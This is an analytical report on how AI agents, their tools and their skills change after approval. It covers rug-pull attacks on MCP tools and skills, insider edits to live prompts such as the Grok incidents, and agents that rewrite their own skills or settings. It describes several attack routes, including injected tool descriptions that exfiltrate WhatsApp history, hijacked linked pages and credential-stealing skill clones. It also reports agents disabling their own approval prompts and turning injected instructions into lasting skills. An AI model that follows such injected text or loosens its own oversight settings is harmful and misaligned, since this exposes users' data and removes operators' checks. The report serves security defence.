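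A standard software inventory may not show that an agent's abilities or permissions have changed. *AgentRiskBOM* (2026) points out that these can change while the model, application code and listed dependencies all look the same. For instance, somebody may have let more actions run without approval or connected a tool that can write data. The paper proposes keeping a versioned record of the agent's authority, which investigators could compare with what the agent did.

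Outside records have gaps too. Kraishan found no tool definitions in any of the MCP registry's 72,606 version records, because the registry's format has no place for them. An investigator who wants to know what a tool's description said last month must rely on the operator's logs or the publisher's history, if either exists.

In *Reliability of AI Agents*, Zhang and Esposito (2026) encountered a mild form of this problem while studying an agent that conducts job interviews. They reconstructed the agent's history from two branches of its code repository. The history showed when engineers had changed the code but not when the new code began serving candidates, so the researchers had to assume the two dates were the same. It also omitted settings kept outside the repository. These gaps only added some uncertainty to the study, but they would also make it hard to establish which logic had rejected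 a particular candidate.

### Three objections

Every useful system changes, and an organisation that discarded all its evidence after each edit would never finish testing. Changes can also improve an agent. In Zhang and Esposito's study of 2,611 interviews, the agent's reliability score rose by 0.53 standard deviations between March and August 2026, and support tickets about interviews fell by about 10% a month relative to those about technical issues. The study can't show that any particular change caused the improvement. These are still good reasons not to read the argument as a case against changing agents. But the three steps still hold, because somebody has to decide which tests each change requires. Ordinary software teams answer that question with regression tests, which check that a change has not broken what worked before. For agents, *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents*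 (2026) finds that evidence linking a diagnosed fault to a validated fix and lasting improvement across releases "remains fragmented".

The provider of a hosted model can change the model behind a fixed name without the operator reloading anything. The interview agent's reliability moved noticeably between recorded releases, and Zhang and Esposito list unannounced changes by the model's provider among the possible reasons, along with unlogged settings and a shifting mix of candidates. They estimate that after about five weeks, uncertainty about the agent's current reliability becomes as large as the biggest change they saw from a release, though the estimate is imprecise and rests on a few sudden shifts. Preventing reloads may therefore not be enough to preserve a test result, even for operators who ask for a fixed model version. This strengthens the case that approvals should expire, since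 the agent in use may differ from the one tested even without a reload.

The hardest objection to answer is that an agent's behaviour varies even when nothing changes. In *Can You Trust Your Finance Agent?*, Galeone, Park and colleagues (2026) ran the same financial research agent seven times on 18 questions. It met between 105 and 123 of 149 grading criteria, a spread of 12 percentage points, and between 15 and 28 criteria switched between pass and fail from one run to the next. A single test result is therefore only a rough measure of the approved version, and a small difference after a reload may be chance. When an automated system then revised the agent, its score rose by 14 points on the questions used for tuning but by only 1.5 on nine new ones, which was well within the noise. Another set of revisions cut costs on the new questions to about a third, a saving too large to attribute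 to chance.

GPT-5.2's jump from 31% to 73% safe runs is far larger than chance would produce, since each figure is based on hundreds of runs. But random variation does increase the testing needed to show that an edit is harmless, especially when the feared outcome is rare. To be 95% confident that an agent attempts some forbidden action in fewer than 1% of runs, an operator needs about 300 independent test runs with no attempts, because 0.99³⁰⁰ is just under 5%. An operator who can't rule out an effect in some other way would have to repeat those runs after each reload.

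## Can a tool or skill turn malicious after it is approved?

Yes, attackers have made malicious changes to tools and skills that people were already using. Such a change is called a rug pull, after the investment fraud in which promoters take buyers' money and disappear.

The harmful change can happen in four places, and each leaves something in place that looks the same as when the reviewer approved it.

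| Route | What changes | What still looks the same |
|---|---|---|
| Definition or instructions | A tool's description, the command that starts it, or a skill's text | The name |
| Code | The program that runs when the agent calls the tool | The name, description and input format |
| Linked content | A web page or file that the skill tells the agent to use | Every file in the skill |
| Control | The person who controls the repository or update channel | The address, and at first perhaps the contents |

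A defence against one kind of change can miss another. For example, a client that keeps a digest of each tool definition will detect a reworded description, but not new code behind an unchanged description.

### Changed definitions and instructions

In April 2025, the security company Invariant Labs built an MCP server with a tool that supplied a random fact of the day. After the user approved the tool, the server replaced the tool's description with one containing instructions for the agent. The agent then used a separate, legitimate WhatsApp tool to send the user's message history to an outside number. The agent didn't have to call the fact tool, because the model read the descriptions of all the connected tools.

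A few months later, Check Point Research found a related flaw in Cursor, which it named MCPoison (CVE-2025-54136). A Cursor project can include a settings file that lists MCP servers and the command that starts each one. Cursor asked the user to approve each new entry but tied the approval to the entry's name. Someone with write access to a shared project could therefore add a harmless entry, wait for a colleague to approve it, and then replace the command. Cursor would run the new command whenever the colleague opened the project, without asking again.

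Cursor itself ran the altered command, so a model trained to ignore suspicious instructions would have given no protection. The attacker needed write access to the project, which a malicious employee would often have. Cursor fixed the flaw in version 1.3, released on 29 July 2025, by requiring new approval after any change to an entry.

A publisher can do much the same to a skill by editing its instructions. AppSec Adventures' *Skill Issues* (2026) summarises a test in which researchers at Orca Security, a cloud security company, got skills through a marketplace's security audits and made them harmful in three ways, one of which was a later update. The marketplace provided no changelog or comparison of the old and new text, so to see what an update had changed, users would have had to keep the old copy and compare the two themselves.

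### New code behind an old definition

The best-known case of a tool turning malicious after approval is postmark-mcp, a package that let agents send email through the Postmark delivery service. An unknown developer copied Postmark's open-source code and published the package in September 2025 on npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages. According to Koi Security, which reported the attack, the first fifteen versions worked as advertised. Version 1.0.16, released on 17 September, added one line that sent a hidden copy of every email to an address the developer controlled.

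The agent still called the same tool with the same inputs, and the intended recipient still got the message. Comparing tool definitions would have shown no change, and a signature covering only the definition would have remained valid. To detect the change, someone had to read the new code or notice the extra recipient in the outgoing mail.

Postmark confirmed that it had not published the package. The number of people affected is uncertain. The package was downloaded 1,643 times before its removal. Koi estimated that about 300 organisations were using it, assuming that a fifth of roughly 1,500 weekly downloads represented active users. Some downloads probably came from automated systems that copy or scan every new package, so the real number may have been far lower.

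Anyone who had installed postmark-mcp had a copy of the code to inspect, but when a tool runs on the publisher's server, the operator sees only its responses. Chen and colleagues' repeated tests show that operators can sometimes detect changes to a hosted tool from outside. But if the tool sent a copy of an email to a third party, its response would not show that.

### Linked content that changes

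In June 2026, the security firm AIR reported an experiment with a skill whose own files did not have to change. According to The Hacker News (2026), AIR wrote a skill called `brand-landingpage` that offered to design a web page using Google's Stitch tool. AIR submitted it to a skill collection on GitHub that had about 36,000 stars, which are bookmarks that people often treat as a sign of quality. The skill was accepted after a few days, and AIR advertised it on Instagram to marketers, salespeople and designers.

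The skill directed the agent to set up Stitch by following documentation on a website that had the product's name in its address but belonged to AIR. At first, the link led to the real Stitch documentation. After people had installed the skill, AIR replaced the page with instructions to download and run a script. The script did nothing except send the user's email address to AIR. AIR counted the addresses and said it had reached about 26,000 agents, some on corporate accounts.

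AIR was about to launch a managed marketplace for skills, so it had a commercial interest in the result. *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill* (Hoppe, 2026) examines the traces on GitHub and marks which parts of AIR's account could be checked independently. The public file supports AIR's description of the skill, but it can't show how many people installed the skill or what happened on their machines.

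| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The skill contained no malicious line | Hoppe read the file, which was still public on 23 September 2026 |
| It sent agents to a website that was not Google's | Hoppe found two links to that site, one labelled as installation documentation |
| It told agents to install software without troubling the user | The instructions are in the public file |
| AIR replaced the linked page after people had installed the skill | AIR's account |
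| The new page reached about 26,000 agents, some on corporate accounts | AIR's count |
| AIR could have taken full control of every agent | AIR's claim, which also depends on each agent's permissions |

The first three rows are enough to show that whoever controls a page that an agent treats as installation instructions can change what the agent installs. The 26,000 figure is relevant to how many people would accept such a skill, and AIR's claim is the only evidence for it.

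Linked pages can also turn harmful when the skill's author has done nothing wrong. Writers of instructions often use made-up web addresses as examples without checking whether somebody owns them. Ahmed (2026), in *Placeholder Domains Used by 349 AI Agent Skills Found Redirecting to Scams*, reports that Manifold Security found such addresses in 349 skills and about 359,000 files on GitHub. The sites redirected visitors on Macs to scams, and cloaked the redirects by showing different content to different visitors. An agent may never open an address that appears only in an example, so the 349 skills were exposed but did not necessarily lead to successful attacks.

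### Repositories and update channels that change hands

An approved skill can turn malicious if an attacker takes over its address. Many marketplaces list skills by pointing to GitHub repositories. If an owner renames their account, the old username can become available. CraftedSignal (2026) describes how an attacker could register that name and put a malicious repository at the old address, and the marketplace would then serve the malicious version. According to CraftedSignal's summary of an academic study, 121 skills from seven repositories were vulnerable to this, so one abandoned username can affect many skills at once.

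AIR's report on what it calls SkillJacking gives a figure of 925 hijacked skills. That isn't comparable to the 121, which were skills an attacker could have taken over, whether or not anyone had. The 925 is also AIR's own count, and the company's figure of 26,000 agents remains unconfirmed.

Attackers can also exploit the channel that distributes a well-known product. On 29 October 2026, a tampered copy of the Claude Code extension was available in Cursor's marketplace for about 11 hours. *Malicious Claude Code Extension Served in Cursor Supply Chain Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the copy collected information about the computer and tried to create a reverse SSH tunnel, a connection that starts inside a network and can let an outsider in.

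Approving the real extension gives little protection here if the editor installs whatever version the marketplace offers under that name. Automatic updates could deliver a tampered version to people who had installed the real one months earlier. A company that waited a day before accepting new versions would have avoided this tampered version, because it was gone within a day.

### Why scanners passed AIR's skill

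Skill marketplaces and security companies offer scanners that inspect a skill before anyone installs it. AIR said that every scanner it tried rated `brand-landingpage` safe. The Hacker News explains that the tools from Cisco and NVIDIA, and those built into the skills.sh marketplace, analyse the skill's main file and the other files supplied with it. The page that would later carry the attack was on AIR's website, so AIR's claim is easy to believe.

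The instructions also contained little to object to. Hoppe highlights four of them, which told the agent to read the documentation on an outside page, "consider the Stitch SDK documentation as the ground truth", install the software if it was missing, and spare the user the technical details. An honest author might write exactly this for a new tool whose installation steps keep changing. Only the address was wrong, and a reader would have to know where Google really hosts Stitch to notice.

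Even a scanner that followed the link would have found nothing harmful at first, because the page still showed the genuine documentation. A scanner could have warned that the skill depended on a page somebody else could edit, and Anthropic's documentation warns users about skills that fetch outside content for this reason. But many legitimate skills also depend on outside pages, and users who see the same warning for half of what they install may stop reading it.

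Repeated scanning is better because it can catch a page that changes for everyone, but agents can still load the changed page before the next scan. Scanning can also fail if the website serves a clean page to scanners and a harmful one to agents, much as the cloaked scam sites treated visitors differently.

Scanners also miss harmful material that is already in the package. *The sorry state of skill distribution* (2026), by the security company Trail of Bits, reports that the company's researchers got harmful test skills past Cisco's scanner, the three scanners on skills.sh, and the detector on ClawHub, the marketplace for OpenClaw skills. Three of the four test skills took less than an hour to devise and build. Some scanners did not inspect every part of a package, and language models used as reviewers could accept a harmful setting if a plausible explanation appeared next to it. The researchers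 could also keep adjusting a skill until it passed, as a real attacker can with any scanner that is open to the public.

Stricter scanners would also flag legitimate skills. Trail of Bits found that Anthropic's skills for handling Office documents use a technique that would look highly suspicious in an unknown skill, apparently to work around a restriction in Anthropic's hosted environment. In the study that CraftedSignal summarises, the share of skills that failed a scan ranged from 3.79% to 41.93% depending on the scanner. Scanners whose results differ by a factor of eleven can't all be measuring the same danger. A company that blocked everything the strictest one flagged would lose a large part of what the marketplaces offer.

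Scanning is still useful. ClawHub added two scanners after reports of malicious campaigns in February 2026. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' threat research team, then examined the marketplace between February and May and found five malicious skills that ClawHub had not blocked. The scanners missed some malicious skills, but their success rate can't be calculated without knowing how many they stopped. A scan gives good evidence about whether the files it examined contained known attack techniques at the time, but much less evidence about what a skill will do after its author changes it.

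### The cloned Paperclip skills

The most fully documented attack on skills so far is in *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* (August 2026) by Zenity Labs, part of a company that sells security for agents. Someone using the name Karli copied the whole public project of Paperclip, a popular AI tool, including its useful and harmless skills, into a GitHub organisation with a similar name. Karli then altered the copy in stages.

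| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2 July | Karli registered a look-alike domain and copied the Paperclip project |
| 5 July | skills.sh first showed installs of the copied skills, whose text was still clean |
| 6 July | Karli added code to the surrounding project that could download and run a hidden program |
| 11 July | Karli added harmful setup instructions in seven places |
| 30 July | Karli added a further way for the program to start, during installation |
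| 2 August | Vercel, which runs skills.sh, and Microsoft, which owns GitHub, had removed the skills and repositories |

By 11 July, the copied skills were on the marketplace's list of trending skills, with a combined 46,600 installs. The new instructions told agents to fetch a program from Karli's server and run it. In Zenity's tests, that program collected passwords, access keys for cloud services and similar secrets, and sent them back. The attacker could change the program at any time because it stayed on the server. The attack used three of the four routes: altered instructions, altered code and outside content that the attacker could replace.

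The main skill files still described ordinary tasks. Karli put the harmful command in a secondary document that the agent was supposed to open only when Paperclip needed installing. Loading documents only when needed is a normal way to save space in the model's context, but here it meant that anyone who read only the main file would have missed the attack.

Karli also published two malicious packages on PyPI, the main registry for Python software. Outside researchers spotted the first in under two hours and the second within an hour, but the harmful versions of the skills stayed up for about three weeks. One reason may be that the packages contained the credential-stealing code, whereas the skills contained only instructions to download it. Older package registries also have far more people watching them.

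Most of this history comes from Zenity, but Amazon's security scanner and an independent researcher had also reported one or both of the Python packages. The two platforms acted within 12 hours of hearing from Zenity. Press reports such as The Next Web's *Malicious AI ‘skills’ turned agents into credential thieves, at scale* repeat Zenity's figures without adding evidence.

By August, skills.sh displayed more than 1.7 million installs for the Paperclip copies, but that total doesn't measure how many people were harmed. It counts repeated installs by the same user and adds together installs of several skills that refer to one another, and some installs may have been automated. Many installs also included no harmful program or never reached the instruction that would have run it. Zenity acknowledges that it does not know how many people lost anything.

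### How common are rug pulls?

Nobody has published a reliable rate of how often approved tools or skills turn malicious. To calculate one, researchers would need a large sample of tools or skills, a copy of each version, and a judgement of which changes were malicious. Each study so far has only some of these.

The first kind of study counts malicious skills at one moment. Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Threat Landscape of Agent Skills*, examined 3,984 skills for the security company Snyk and confirmed 76 malicious payloads, or about one for every 52 skills. The malware-scanning service VirusTotal published *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* in October 2026, after an analysis of 35,878 submitted skills. A single copy of a file can't show whether someone hid text from a reviewer or added it after the review. A skill that was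 harmless on the day of the count but harmful a month later would also count as clean.

Many malicious skills are malicious from the start. AIR reported one such campaign, TrojanPony, in late November 2026. *TrojanPony Hid Windows Malware in Fake AI Coding Skills* (Faisal, 2026) reports that attackers put malware inside working copies of popular skills in 487 GitHub repositories, and that three security scanners passed them. Users installed the copies believing they were improved versions. The first check failed, and keeping the skills unchanged afterwards would only have preserved the malware.

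Other studies track tools and skills over time but do not sort the changes by intent. Kraishan's study of the MCP registry and Wang and colleagues' histories of skills both show that ordinary change is very common, so an operator who investigates every change will spend nearly all their time on harmless ones and may become less careful by the time a malicious one arrives.

TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reports that, besides the Paperclip copies, Zenity found dozens of other malicious or dangerous skills and hundreds of empty package names that it believes attackers were keeping for later. Reserving an empty name is an easy way to prepare a rug pull, but people also reserve names for good reasons or forget about them, so it is unclear how many will be used in attacks.

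### Demonstrations and attacks with victims

Researchers created several of the best-known cases to expose a weakness. These cases show what an attacker could do, but they provide little evidence of how often attackers do it or how much harm results.

| Case | Demonstration or attack? | Reported scale |
|---|---|---|
| Invariant Labs' WhatsApp test, 2025 | Demonstration | The researchers' own set-up |
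| MCPoison, 2025 | Demonstration of a flaw that Cursor then fixed | Cursor versions before 1.3 |
| postmark-mcp, 2025 | Attack | 1,643 downloads |
| Orca Security's skills, 2026 | Demonstration, with code running on users' systems | Three methods of attack |
| AIR's landing-page skill, 2026 | Demonstration on members of the public | About 26,000 agents, by AIR's count |
| Paperclip copies, 2026 | Attack | Over 1.7 million installs, not unique users |
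| Placeholder domains, 2026 | Live scam sites | 349 skills containing the addresses |
| Tampered Claude Code extension, 2026 | Attack | About 11 hours in the marketplace |

AIR's experiment is hard to classify because the script was harmless by design, but it ran on the machines of people who had presumably not agreed to take part and collected their email addresses. Its figure is the only one in the table meant to count agents that ran the changed instructions. Downloads, installs and hours online measure how many people might have been exposed.

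The strongest evidence of real attacks comes from postmark-mcp and the Paperclip copies. In both cases, researchers could compare a clean version with a later malicious one, and someone outside the company that reported the attack confirmed part of its account. Neither case has a reliable count of victims. Stolen credentials are rarely traceable to the skill that leaked them, and users whose agents completed the task as usual had little reason to look for a problem.

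Removing a malicious skill from the marketplace doesn't end the exposure. Zenity warned that copied instructions could remain on users' machines, in other repositories and on sites that republish skills. Users have to find and delete those copies themselves, and anyone whose agent ran the program has to replace every password and key it could reach.

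## Who can alter a running agent from inside?

An employee who can edit the operator's prompts doesn't have to get strangers to install anything, unlike the people behind postmark-mcp and the Paperclip copies. If the agent reloads its prompts while it runs, a saved edit takes effect on the running agent. Permission to edit is therefore permission to deploy in practice, though the operator's access list may still describe it as a right to edit content.

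### Where operators keep live prompts

Operators often keep prompts and settings outside the agent's code, in a file, a database or a prompt-management service, so staff can correct a sentence without a code release. A prompt-management service stores prompts centrally and supplies the current version when an application requests it. Many of these services keep old versions and mark one version as live. The history is useful to investigators, but anyone who can change which version is live can change how the agent behaves without altering any stored version.

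The people and programs with this access usually include:

- developers and prompt writers, who need it to fix mistakes and may keep it long after the first release
- support and product staff, who adjust the agent's tone or add answers to common questions
- automation accounts, which scripts use to update settings without a person present
- other agents that the operator uses to configure or maintain this one

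Administrators of the underlying database can also change the prompts, even if nobody thinks of them as working on the agent.

Accounts that software uses often have more access than their task requires. Pillar Security's *A WIF Of Fresh Access* describes a Google coding agent that ran automatically on a public GitHub project. Researchers posted an issue there with hidden instructions for the agent and eventually gained Editor access to a Google Cloud project, which lets the holder change most of the project's contents. Unit 42 found excessive default permissions on an agent deployed on another Google service. An account with such broad rights can often change an agent's settings too, though neither team was studying prompt edits.

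An intruder who gains write access to the prompt store has the same power as an employee. CodeWall reports in *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform* that in February 2026 its automated attack tool found a flaw in Lilli, the internal AI assistant of the consulting firm McKinsey. The flaw let the tool read and write Lilli's production database, which also held the system prompts, without logging in. CodeWall did not change the prompts, but says that an intruder could have done so with a single database command: "No deployment needed. No code change." Promptfoo, which makes tools for testing AI systems, points out that the flaw was an ordinary web vulnerability. The AI made the consequences worse, because anyone who could write to the database could also change the prompts.

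McKinsey fixed the flaw within hours of learning of it, and DHInsights reports that a forensic review found no evidence of unauthorised access to client data. CodeWall, which sells automated attack testing, says that prompts "rarely have access controls, version history, or integrity monitoring", but gives no figures. Its claim that a modified prompt leaves no log trail is too general, since an operator can configure a database to record every write. It is worth checking before an incident whether this logging covers the prompts.

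### A code release and a live edit compared

The table sets an ordinary code release beside an edit to a live prompt that has no extra controls.

| Step | Code release | Live prompt edit |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | A developer changes a separate copy | An editor changes the text that the agent is using |
| Review | A colleague has to approve the change | Nobody else has to see it |
| Build | Software packages the approved code as a new artefact with its own digest | There is no build, so the agent's package and version number stay the same |
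| Tests | Automated tests run, and a failure stops the release | The editor may try a few questions |
| Deployment | A release system installs the new version, often for a small group first | The agent picks up the new text, often for all users at once |
| Record | The history gives the author, reviewer, version and time | The store may keep only the latest text |
| Undoing | Engineers redeploy the previous artefact | Someone restores the old text, if a copy exists |

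The middle column describes good practice, and many software teams fall short of it. Operators can apply these checks to prompts too, for example by requiring a second person's approval. Many live edits are also urgent corrections that a full release would delay. But someone editing a live prompt can often skip all the checks at once, and may not realise it, because the screen looks like a document editor.

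How much harm an editor can do depends on what the store holds besides prompts. Someone who can change only the wording of a prompt is limited to the tools and permissions the agent already has, though these may still allow a lot of harm if the agent can issue refunds or read customer records. If the store also holds the tool list and the approval rules, the editor can remove those limits.

### The Grok prompt changes of February and May 2025

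Two incidents at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, are the best-known cases of staff changing a live prompt without permission. xAI's chatbot, Grok, searches the web and answers questions on the social network X.

In February 2025, users noticed that Grok's search instructions included a line telling it to ignore sources that said Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. They could find it because xAI did not try to keep its system prompts secret. xAI cofounder Igor Babuschkin said that an employee "pushed the change because they thought it would help" (The Decoder, 2025). He called the change "obviously not in line with our values", and xAI reversed it after users complained. Babuschkin also pointed out that the employee had come from OpenAI (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*).

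In another post, since deleted, Babuschkin said the employee had made the change "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation". The programmer Simon Willison reproduces the post in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*. If Babuschkin was right, one well-meaning person could change a public chatbot's instructions alone, and somebody with worse intentions could have used the same access.

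The second change came at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May. According to an xAI statement quoted by Gizmodo, somebody made an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt of the Grok bot that replies to posts on X, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. For a few hours, Grok brought up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) gives the example of a baseball podcast that asked for a player's statistics.

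This time xAI did have a review process for prompt changes, but the company said that it "was circumvented", according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). xAI promised further checks to stop employees from changing the prompt without review, and said it would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub and keep them up to date. It did not name the person responsible and, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*, did not say what had happened to the staff involved.

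xAI has not explained how somebody got round the review. But for that to be possible, at least one route to the live prompt must not have passed through it. A review process gives little protection against insiders if the people it covers can still write to the prompt directly.

Both changes were also easy to notice. The February one was in a prompt that anyone could read, and the May one made Grok talk about South Africa to baseball fans. Far fewer people would see a small change to a company's internal agent, such as a preference for one supplier, and its effects would be less strange. The known cases therefore probably overrepresent edits that are easy to notice.

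### Did xAI keep its promises?

Outsiders can check whether xAI published its prompts, but they have little way of knowing whether it closed the route around its review.

xAI did put the prompts on GitHub in May 2025, but less than two months later Grok began posting antisemitic messages, including some that praised Hitler. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports xAI's explanation that a 7 July update to code the bot depended on had restored a set of retired instructions. The update was live for 16 hours before xAI temporarily disabled the bot. By this account, the cause was a mistake in an ordinary update, not a rogue employee. A rule requiring review of prompt edits would not necessarily have prevented it, since the change was in the code that assembled the instructions.

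The published prompts would not have revealed the problem either. xAI quoted a line from the instructions it blamed, and that line described Grok as unafraid to offend people who are politically correct. Willison found that it had never appeared in the public repository. xAI updated the repository by hand, and Willison urged the company to update it automatically whenever a new prompt went live.

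People outside the engineering team may also have had access to the prompt. According to Maginative (2025), Musk wrote on 12 July that he had spent several hours trying to solve the problem with the system prompt. It is unclear whether he was working on the live version, but a company can't easily enforce a review rule that its owner can ignore.

xAI published changes for some months afterwards. Willison (2025) links to a public record of a 15 July change meant to stop Grok from basing its opinions on what Musk had said. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) found in November 2025 that xAI was still releasing prompts regularly, but found no such transparency for the leading systems of OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Meta.

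Then the updates appear to have stopped. At the end of May 2026, SourcePulse's *grok-prompts*, a page on a site that tracks GitHub projects, showed that the repository had not changed for six months. xAI probably didn't leave all of Grok's prompts alone for that long. A month earlier, Willison (2026) had described Anthropic as the only major AI lab that published the system prompts of its chat products. So xAI seems to have kept its promise to publish for about half a year, with at least one important gap.

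### One edit permission on Google's agent platform

The Grok changes affected the chatbot whose prompt somebody had edited. In July 2026, the security company Varonis described a flaw in Dialogflow CX, a Google Cloud service that companies use to build customer-service chatbots and voice assistants. The flaw let someone with permission to edit one agent take over others.

Varonis' *Rogue Agent* (2026) explains that developers on this service write Playbooks, which set out how a conversation should go. A Playbook can include Code Blocks, which are short Python programs that run during the conversation. Anyone with permission to update Playbooks could therefore also run code. An administrator could grant this permission for a single agent, and might reasonably have thought it only allowed someone to edit text.

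Google ran this code in an environment that all the agents with Code Blocks in the same cloud project shared. Varonis's researchers tested the flaw in their own project, and the attack worked in four steps:

1. Someone with the edit permission on one agent added a Code Block.
2. When the block ran, it replaced a system file that handled every Code Block in the shared environment.
3. From then on, the altered file ran whenever any of those agents used a Code Block. It could read the conversation, send it to an outside server and make the agent post a message, such as a request to enter a password again.
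4. The attacker put the original Code Block back.

After the last step, the management screen again displayed the approved version, while the altered file kept running. Google's standard logs did not record the replacement, and customers could not inspect the environment. This kind of drift is especially hard to detect, because an administrator who checked every Playbook would have found nothing wrong. The earlier updates to the Playbook did leave entries in an audit log, but someone had to look for them.

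The Hacker News (2026) reports that the attack required a malicious insider or a stolen developer account and affected only agents that used Code Blocks. Varonis reported the flaw in November 2025, and Google issued a first fix in April 2026 and a complete one in June. In Axios' *Google patched AI chatbot flaw that could have exposed customer conversations* (2026), a Google spokesperson said the company had "fully mitigated" the underlying issue and knew of no customer who had been compromised. Google has confirmed the flaw and the fix, but the technical details come from Varonis.

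The spokesperson added that customers did not have to do anything. According to Varonis, both companies still recommend that customers check their past Playbook updates for suspicious ones. The statements are compatible because Google could install the fix itself, but only a customer can recognise an edit that none of its own staff made.

The same service has had other flaws of this kind. OffSeq's *CVE-2025-12952* describes one that was fixed in February 2025. Developers who could edit an agent's connections to outside services could use it to gain rights over the whole project. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-4764* (2026) describes another, which Google fixed in March 2026. It allowed users with certain roles to take over a project by importing a specially made Playbook. In all three cases, users who could change one agent could gain power over much more than that agent, so an operator can't judge from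 an edit permission's name how dangerous it is.

### When a careful change goes wrong

Most people who edit a live agent are trying to improve it, but their mistakes reach users the same way sabotage would. Testing reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, as Anthropic found in April 2026 with Claude Code.

On 16 April, Anthropic added an instruction to the system prompt to make the agent less wordy. The instruction limited the agent to 25 words between tool calls and 100 words for a final answer (InfoQ, 2026). Anthropic had tested it for weeks without finding any loss of quality. But the company later ran a broader set of tests, removing parts of the prompt to measure their effect, and found that quality had dropped by 3% on two of its models. It withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

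A 3% loss is hard to detect. It is much smaller than the spread between identical runs of Galeone and colleagues' finance agent, though the tasks were different. Anthropic also says the instruction caused harm in combination with other prompt changes, so a test of the instruction alone might have missed it.

The instruction was one of three changes behind a longer run of complaints about Claude Code. The others were a bug that repeatedly deleted the record of the model's earlier reasoning and a new default for how much effort the model put into a task. Each affected different users at different times, so they looked like a vague, general decline. Anthropic began investigating in early March, but at first could not reproduce the problems or distinguish the complaints from the usual variation in feedback. It could later work out what it had changed and when, which is much harder for an operator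 that keeps only the latest text.

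## What happens when an agent can rewrite itself?

Anthropic's staff could test their new instruction for weeks before users got it. An agent with write access to its own skills or settings can change them and be using the new version seconds later, often with nobody watching. Many developers build this ability in on purpose because it lets an agent learn from its work, but it can also make a temporary failure permanent.

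### The self-modification loop

When the agent itself makes the edit, the reload cycle becomes a loop:

1. While working, the agent writes to part of its own runtime logic, such as a skill, a settings file, a hook or a plugin.
2. A watcher notices the saved file, and the agent software loads the new version.
3. The agent's next step runs under the new logic.
4. That step may include another edit.

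An error can therefore build on itself, since a bad instruction may influence the next instruction that the agent writes.

Some products give agents instructions for doing this. OpenClaw's *Configuration* advises "agents and automation" to look up a setting's documentation before editing it. OpenClaw's Gateway blocks writes that look accidental, such as one that would shrink the configuration file by more than half, unless the write explicitly allows destructive changes. This check protects an owner whose agent overwrites the file by mistake, but it wouldn't stop a one-line edit that loosens the approval rules.

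### Memory, instructions, code and permissions

The danger of a self-edit depends largely on which checks remain after it. The table lists four kinds of edit, from least to most risky.

| What the agent writes | Example | What can still prevent harm |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | A note that customers who get refunds leave good ratings | The model may disregard the note, and all permissions still apply |
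| Instructions | A skill step that sends settings files to an outside address | The model may refuse the step, and all permissions still apply |
| Code | A hook or plugin that sends the same files | The operating system or a sandbox may block it, but the model no longer has a say |
| Permissions | A setting that turns off approval prompts | Only limits that the agent can't edit |

This order is a rule of thumb, and the categories overlap. A skill in Claude Code can contain shell commands, so writing one may amount to writing code. Memory can also affect more conversations than a skill does. Hermes Agent, an open-source agent from Nous Research, includes its short memory in every conversation but loads a skill's full text only when the skill is relevant.

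Hermes plugin code runs inside the agent's own process with the user's permissions, according to Nous Research's *Build a Hermes Plugin*. A plugin needs the user's approval to use certain privileged functions, such as replacing a built-in tool, but Nous Research describes this arrangement as "consent + audit, not a sandbox".

Nous Research's *Security* explains that the Hermes agent's file-editing tools can't write to places such as the folder that holds the user's SSH keys. But they can write to the main settings file, which contains the approval rules, and changes to those rules take effect immediately. As documented, an agent could therefore turn off approvals and run its next command without asking, although Hermes would still block a short list of catastrophic commands, such as wiping the whole disk. The file-editing restrictions also don't cover the terminal tool, which runs under the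 same user account. Nous Research acknowledges that the restrictions reduce accidental damage but do not contain a hostile or compromised agent.

Tightening the rules can take longer to have an effect than loosening them. Hermes reads its list of permanently approved commands at startup, so if the owner removes a command from the file during a session, the command may stay approved in that session until a restart.

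### How a passing injection becomes permanent

A prompt injection is hostile text that an agent reads while working, for example on a web page, and then follows as if it came from the user. Normally its influence ends with the conversation. But if the agent saves the injected instruction in a skill or settings file, later sessions load it, even if the web page is gone.

Saving the text also gives it a higher status, for the same reason Xu and Wu gave for why agents follow outdated instruction files. An agent first reads a sentence from a web page as tool output, but after copying it into a skill, the agent reads it as part of a procedure. The file may list the agent as its author and not mention the web page.

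In August 2025, Microsoft fixed a flaw in GitHub Copilot (CVE-2025-53773) that let injected text make the agent switch off its own approval prompts by editing a settings file.

*Practice Makes Unsafe* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest experimental evidence on persistence. In one of its examples, a user asks an agent to add a Git hook, a script that runs automatically when a programmer uses the version-control system Git. The script sends local settings files to a "team" address, and the user asks the agent to save it as the standard convention. The agent turns the work into a skill. Many tasks later, the agent is asked in a new session only for the standard Git hooks. It follows the skill and sends the files out again, whereas the same request is safe without the skill.

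The researchers built 25 sequences of 21 tasks. In each, the agent did nine malicious tasks and nine related harmless ones in alternating blocks of three, updating its skills after each block. It then did three harmless tasks in a new session. The researchers erased everything except the skills between tasks, so any harm that carried over had to come through them. They tested Claude Code, Codex, Hermes and OpenClaw with various methods of learning skills, for a total of 21 combinations.

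All 21 combinations wrote unsafe skills, and 15 carried harm into the new session. Learning helped the agents complete more harmless tasks in 15 combinations but increased harm on the malicious tasks in 17. A developer who compared the methods only by useful work would have missed the harm.

The experiment shows that the route works but not how often it would succeed in practice. The attacker wrote half of the tasks the agent learned from, whereas someone who plants text on a web page may get only one chance. All four agents also ran on the MiniMax-M2.7 model, so the results for Claude Code and Codex do not show how those products behave with Anthropic's or OpenAI's models.

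### The Darwin Gödel Machine

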